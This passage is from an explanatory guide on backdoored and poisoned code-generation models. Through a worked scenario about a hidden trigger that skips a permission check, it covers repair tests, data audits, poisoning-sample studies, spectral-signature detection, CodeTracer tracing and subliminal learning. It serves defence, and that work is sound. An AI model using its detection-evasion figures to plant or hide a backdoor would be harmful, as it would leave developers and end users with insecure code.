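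HumanEval has the same weakness as MMLU because its tasks are fixed, so the small losses that Tran and colleagues measured for CURE don't rule out larger ones near the replaced functions. After removing `torch.norm`, a company should test `torch.linalg.norm`, NumPy's `norm` function and other PyTorch distance functions. Some damage is obvious even on fixed tests. In one *UNBIND* comparison, two rival methods suppressed the target code more strongly than *UNBIND* did, but the models then solved none of the tasks on two standard coding tests.

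### When suppression is enough

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes most gradient-based unlearning as behavioural suppression, meaning the model stops giving the unwanted answers to ordinary prompts but may still contain the knowledge. *SoK* (2025) calls suppression the more pragmatic goal, because full removal often requires changing every weight and is hard to guarantee.

For an old library call, suppression is usually enough. Nobody gains from making Mira's editor write `torch.norm`, and her linter will catch any calls that occasionally get through. Deletion could even do harm, because the model has to recognise old calls to replace them when she asks it to update a program from 2019. The probes in CodeUnlearn-Bench may therefore have found knowledge that a developer would want to keep.

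A small remaining chance of the bad behaviour matters more if someone planted it, because that person may know the trigger. Suppose a repair leaves a 1 per cent chance that Alder-Web skips the permission check when a request mentions the Larkspur portal. At the rate assumed for DUP, one such request every 20 days, Mira would see a bad answer about once in five and a half years. But someone who can put text in front of the model, for example through a bug report that her editor passes along, can use the trigger repeatedly. Over 100 requests with the trigger, that person has a 63 per cent chance of getting the vulnerable code at least once.

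A repair may also work only on the prompts used to make it, as in the sleeper agents experiments, or weaken when someone later fine-tunes the model or compresses it to run on a laptop. A company should therefore treat a suppressed backdoor as still present, and use the repaired model only where a bad line of code can do little damage.

### Five tests for a repaired model

The company should run these tests on the original model too, and on a clean model such as Alder if it has one.

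1. Unseen contexts. The company writes new requests that played no part in the repair. For an old call, these come from different projects and include old surrounding code. For a planted behaviour, they include rewordings of the trigger, its parts, related names, and other places where it could appear, such as a comment or a file name.

2. Many samples. The tester collects at least 300 answers from varied requests, at the editor's settings and again with top-p at 1.0. If none of 300 independent answers shows the behaviour, she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate on such requests is below 1 per cent. That may satisfy her for `torch.norm`, but for a missing permission check she should want thousands.

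3. Later fine-tuning. The company trains a copy on the kind of clean code it expects to use later, then repeats the tests. For old calls, it can also train a copy on a few old functions and check whether others return.

4. Compression. The tester repeats everything on the exact file that developers will run. A pass at 16 bits doesn't carry over to 4.

5. Unrelated coding tasks. The company runs HumanEval or a similar test, adds fresh tasks close to the removed behaviour, and executes the programs. Where the repaired model fails and the original succeeded, someone should read the answers.

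## Auditing the training data instead

All five tests examine a finished model. Someone who has the training examples can look for the problem there before training. Suppose Mira's company drops Alder-Web and trains its own adapter for Alder. Her colleagues' reviewed code yields only 5,000 examples, so the company adds 95,000 functions from public repositories. Strangers wrote these functions too, but this time the company can inspect every line.

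### Routine checks

The company first records each example's repository, commit, author account and date. If one example is found to be harmful, the company can pull out everything else from the same account. The date roughly indicates which library versions the author was using. If a language model generated the example, the record should name that model.

Next the company removes duplicates, because copies give one person's code extra weight in training. A hash finds exact copies. To find near copies, a program can cut each function into overlapping runs of five tokens, then divide the number of runs two functions share by the number of distinct runs across both. If each function has 40 runs and they share 36, the result is 36 / 44, or 0.82. The company might keep one function from each group above 0.8. It should review the largest groups before deleting the extra copies. Most will be popular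 snippets, but dozens of near copies from a few new accounts would be a reason to check everything else those accounts wrote.

The malware and weakness scanners from the earlier checks also work on training examples. A false alarm does little harm here, since losing one example out of 100,000 has no noticeable effect. Missed weaknesses are the bigger problem. Suppose 10 per cent of the 100,000 examples contain a weakness and CodeQL makes mistakes at the rates that Firouzi and Ghafari measured. Dropping everything it flags would remove about 3,400 of the 10,000 weak examples and 9,900 of the 90,000 sound ones, so the share of weak code would fall only from 10 to 7.6 per cent. The company should also extract and scan code in comments and documentation, because the model trains on it too.

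Outdated calls are the easiest to find. The company already has a list of old and new calls, and a program that reads the import lines can check all 100,000 examples against it. The program can then drop or rewrite the matches, although changing the name isn't always enough, as with `torch.svd`. A few examples that show an old call next to its replacement are worth keeping so the model can still help update old programs.

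Finally, a program collects every package name and looks it up in the registry, as Mira did with the model's answers. A quicker way is to read only the examples that import packages the company doesn't already use. A package that appears in five examples, all from one account, deserves more attention than one that appears in 5,000.

### How few bad examples are enough

Auditors could also read a random sample of the training data. How much that helps depends on how many bad examples it takes to change a model.

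Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

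Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. How well the trigger worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it changed little when they varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

None of these behaviours involved writing code, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

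For code, the number of poisoned files needed may be even smaller. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, fine-tuned a code-completion model on 80,000 clean Python files plus 20 poisoned ones, using seven published poisoning methods. When triggered, the model produced the planted weakness 35 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the method and the weakness.

A fixed number is bad news for anyone who reads a sample. If the company reads n of its N examples, each bad one has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. With b bad examples, the chance of missing them all is therefore about

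(1 − n/N)ᵇ

With 250 bad examples among 100,000, a sample of 1,000 misses them all about 8 per cent of the time (0.99²⁵⁰).

| Examples in the set | Bad examples | Chance that a sample of 1,000 misses them all | Sample needed to include at least one, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 250 | under 0.001% | about 240 |
| 100,000 | 250 | 8% | about 1,200 |
| 80,000 | 20 | 78% | about 11,000 |
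| 10 million | 250 | 97.5% | about 120,000 |

Reviewing 1,200 examples at one minute each takes 20 hours, and reviewing 120,000 takes 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. If tern42 published his 20,000 examples, they would be much easier to sample than the data behind Alder. A promise that a dataset is "99.9 per cent clean" means little without the dataset's size, since it allows 100 bad examples in 100,000 and 10,000 in 10 million.

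The table's figures hold only if the reader recognises a bad example on sight. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people identified only 4.45 per cent of the poisoned code. At that rate, the chance in the second row of finding no bad examples rises from 8 to about 89 per cent. A reader who does find two or three would still leave about 247 in the set.

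### Looking for statistical outliers

A program can rank the training examples by how unusual they are, so that people read the strangest first or the company drops them. The best-known method is spectral signatures, which other researchers developed for images. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) adapted it to source code. The method relies on the idea that a model has to represent a trigger somewhere in its activations to respond to it.

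The company first trains a model on the suspect data, poison included. For each example x, it then records a list of activations R(x), such as the output of the part of the network that reads the code. It subtracts the average R̂ over all examples and finds the k directions in which the results vary most. These are the top k singular vectors, from the same decomposition that the adapter detectors use on weights. With V as the matrix of these directions, the outlier score is

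s(x) = ‖(R(x) − R̂) Vᵀ‖

An example's score is its distance from the average, measured along those k directions only. If k is 2 and an example lies 3 units from the average in one direction and 4 in the other, its score is 5. An ordinary example at 0.5 and 1 scores about 1.1. The company removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again on the rest. The image version used a single direction, but code triggers can vary in many ways, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi settled on ten directions.

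The method was tested on models that predict a function's name from its code. The triggers were lines of code that never run, either always the same or varied at random. On Python data with 1 per cent poison and one fixed wrong answer, the method found at least 99.8 per cent of the poisoned examples when it used the best choice of activations, and after retraining the trigger never worked. On Java data with varied triggers, the method found only 3.9 per cent using the same choice, and the trigger still worked 97.6 per cent of the time after retraining.

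Removing most of the poisoned examples can leave an attack almost as effective. In another Java test, the method removed 64.5 per cent of them, but the trigger's success rate fell only from 93.6 to 88.6 per cent. About 1,750 poisoned functions remained from a training set of about 490,000, far more than the 250 that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Le and colleagues returned to the method in October 2025 with newer models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, which they trained to summarise Python functions in a sentence. They ran 252 experiments, trying 28 settings on each of nine kinds of poisoning. The usual setting, k = 10, already stopped the trigger completely in the three cases with 1 per cent poison. The table shows how often the trigger still worked in the other six.

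| Trigger | Share of data poisoned | Usual setting | Best of the 28 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Always the same | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Varied at random | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Varied at random | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adapted to each function | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to each function | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The last column is optimistic because the researchers could see which setting had worked, and a company auditing its own data can't. Le and colleagues found no setting that worked everywhere. The pattern was clearest when 1 per cent of the data was poisoned: the trigger worked 10.8 per cent of the time on average with ten or more directions and 97.8 per cent with three or fewer. At 5 and 10 per cent, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were smaller than the margins of error, and the trigger still worked at least three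 quarters of the time on average.

The company should therefore use many directions, since 250 bad examples in 100,000 is only 0.25 per cent, and neither study tested a rate that low. A much higher rate might show up in the model's test scores. When Le and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the data, including the part held back for testing, the model's summaries scored about 26 on a 100-point scale of similarity to the reference texts, compared with 17.7 for a clean model. If a model scores much higher on its own held-back data than published results would suggest, the company has reason to look harder.

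The results on a newer model are weaker. On Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, raising k from 10 to 50 cut the trigger's success rate from 25 to 12.5 per cent in one test and from 100 to 50 per cent in another. In the third test, the rate stayed at 100 per cent. All these figures are multiples of 12.5, so they may come from as few as eight test cases.

It is also hard to judge whether the cleaning worked without retraining the model for every setting. Researchers usually measure the share of poisoned examples that the method removed. Le and colleagues found that this only loosely predicts whether the trigger still works (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). The share of the remaining examples that are clean predicts it better, at 0.76. Both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so the company could plant a few hundred examples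 of its own, with a made-up trigger and a harmless reply, and check which settings remove them.

The procedure takes two training runs, or about six hours for an adapter that takes three hours to train, and discards 10 to 15 per cent of the data. Quality hardly suffered in the tests by Le and colleagues, but the company might still prefer to have someone read the outliers from its own 5,000 reviewed examples before dropping them.

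### Tracing a bad answer back to its source

An audit gets much easier once the model has misbehaved, because the company then knows what to look for. Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer for this situation. It needs one harmful answer, the prompt that produced it and the fine-tuning data, but not the model's weights or any record of its training.

A language model first writes a description of the harmful answer. For an answer that displays a web page without cleaning the user's input, this includes the type of weakness, a simplified form of the code and other ways of writing the same thing. CodeTracer then cuts every training file into functions and turns each into a list of numbers, such that functions with similar code get similar lists. It scores each file d by its function dᵢ that is most similar to the harmful snippet c:

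H(c, d) = maxᵢ similarity(c, dᵢ)

Scoring whole files would hide a bad function among the harmless code around it. Finally, the language model checks each of the 500 highest-scoring files for the unsafe behaviour in the description.

Across eight kinds of poisoning and three weaknesses, CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the poisoned files. The ten earlier tracing methods that Gao and colleagues tried usually missed more than half. Each CodeTracer trace took less than a minute and cost $0.33. After the researchers removed the files that CodeTracer found, the triggers worked at most 3 per cent of the time. CodeTracer also flagged 25 to 72 of the 80,000 clean files. The set held only 20 poisoned files, so most of the flagged files were harmless, but losing a few dozen clean files doesn't matter.

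CodeTracer's accuracy depends on having the harmful answer. When Gao and colleagues searched the same kind of data without one, CodeQL missed disguised weaknesses, review by a language model was ineffective, and grouping the examples by their activations failed to separate the bad from the good. Cost isn't the obstacle, since if 500 comparisons cost $0.33, 100,000 cost about $66.

The method starts from a harmful answer, so somebody has to receive one and recognise it first. It can also go wrong if someone submits a false report to get good files removed, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review reports. If Alder-Web skipped the permission check for the Larkspur portal, Mira couldn't run the trace herself, but she could send the prompt and the answer to tern42, who could run it if he still had his training examples.

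### What a data audit can't reach

Outsiders can't run any of these checks on most models on a hub, because most uploaders don't even declare a dataset. If tern42 did publish a file of 20,000 examples, Mira could confirm that the training data was poisoned by finding poisoned examples in the file, but finding none wouldn't show that the data was clean. He might have left some out, and neither the weights nor a signature could rule that out.

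The base model leaves a larger gap in the audit, because the company doesn't have the laboratory's training data. Even if it did, auditing that data would be at least as difficult as the case in the last row of the sampling table.

Even examples that look clean can pass on some influence. Cloud and colleagues (2025), as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" that started from the same base model and trained only on those numbers became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same effect with code in place of numbers, after filters had removed every reference to cats. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a backdoor passed from one model to another this way, although the effect was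 sensitive to the exact setup.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and usually weakened or vanished when the instructions in use differed from those in training. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, can recover the hidden trait from the weight changes without knowing it in advance, but they need several datasets from the same teacher. If the company recorded which model generated each example, it can take a simpler precaution and leave out everything that another version of Alder wrote, because the effect normally requires teacher and student to share a base model.

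### Filtering before training or unlearning afterwards

When the training data are available, cleaning them before training seems to have a more lasting effect than repairing the model afterwards. The best evidence comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who studied dangerous biology rather than code in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents related to biological weapons removed.

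The filter first checked each document against a list of keywords and kept the approximately 92 per cent that contained fewer than two of them. The stricter version removed all the rest. The milder version used a small classifier to recheck some of them, which kept many harmless biology texts in the training data. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

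They then trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that had seen the text and were later treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations for an unwanted subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The old library calls in CodeUnlearn-Bench came back after a small amount of fine-tuning, much as the biology knowledge did after circuit breaking.

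It is uncertain how far this carries over to code. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. If so, a habit of writing insecure code may survive filtering, because many ordinary programs teach it. A backdoor is closer to precise knowledge, since it comes from a few examples, but a keyword filter only works if the subject is known in advance. The company has a list of old library calls, but dropping every program that contains `torch.norm` could harm the model far more than dropping texts on one branch of biology. Rewriting the call instead would avoid this.

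The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Similarly, a model that had never seen `torch.norm` would probably copy the old call from a file the developer has open.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Access needed | Cost | What it can miss | Whether anyone can verify the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the data and retrain | Every training example and a trusted base model | Hours of computing for an adapter, plus days of checking; far more for a base model | Rare or disguised examples; problems in the base model | The company that trained the model can; outsiders can't tell from the weights |
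| Inspect the weights and unlearn | The weights, examples of the bad behaviour and, for most searches, the base model | Seconds to days for the search, often hours for the repair, then a full round of tests | Triggers that the search doesn't find; other behaviours from the same fine-tuning | Only that the behaviour no longer appears in tests |
| Check the output | The model's answers | A little time for every answer, as long as the model is in use | Weaknesses that the scanners and reviewers overlook | For each answer, but not for the model |
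| Discard the model | A replacement | The lost skill, or the work of training a new adapter | Problems in the replacement; code that the old model already wrote | Yes, a hash confirms which file is now in use |

The first and third remedies overlap more than they appear to in the table, because both depend on the same scanners. If CodeQL catches 34 per cent of weak programs, two independent scans at that rate would catch 56 per cent. But if CodeQL misses a certain way of skipping a permission check in the training data, it will probably miss the same lines when the model writes them. A company that relies on both remedies should use different tools for each, or have a person review any output that affects passwords, permissions or payments.

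For finding outdated library calls, few methods work better than running a linter on the model's output. An audit is worth adding only if the company is training an adapter anyway, when it takes very little extra work.

How to handle a suspected backdoor depends on who has the training data. The company can remove the bad examples from its own set, look for others like them, and retrain the adapter in an afternoon. Mira can't do this because she doesn't have the data behind tern42's model. Discarding the model still takes less work than unlearning the backdoor, and is easier to verify.

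Discarding the model doesn't remove the code it has already written. If Mira accepted 30 suggestions a day for 60 working days, about 1,800 pieces of Alder-Web's code are now in her company's programs. The version history shows which lines she added after installing the model, so the company can scan those again and read the ones that control access. If she has kept one of the harmful answers, a search like CodeTracer's could find similar ones in the company's own code.
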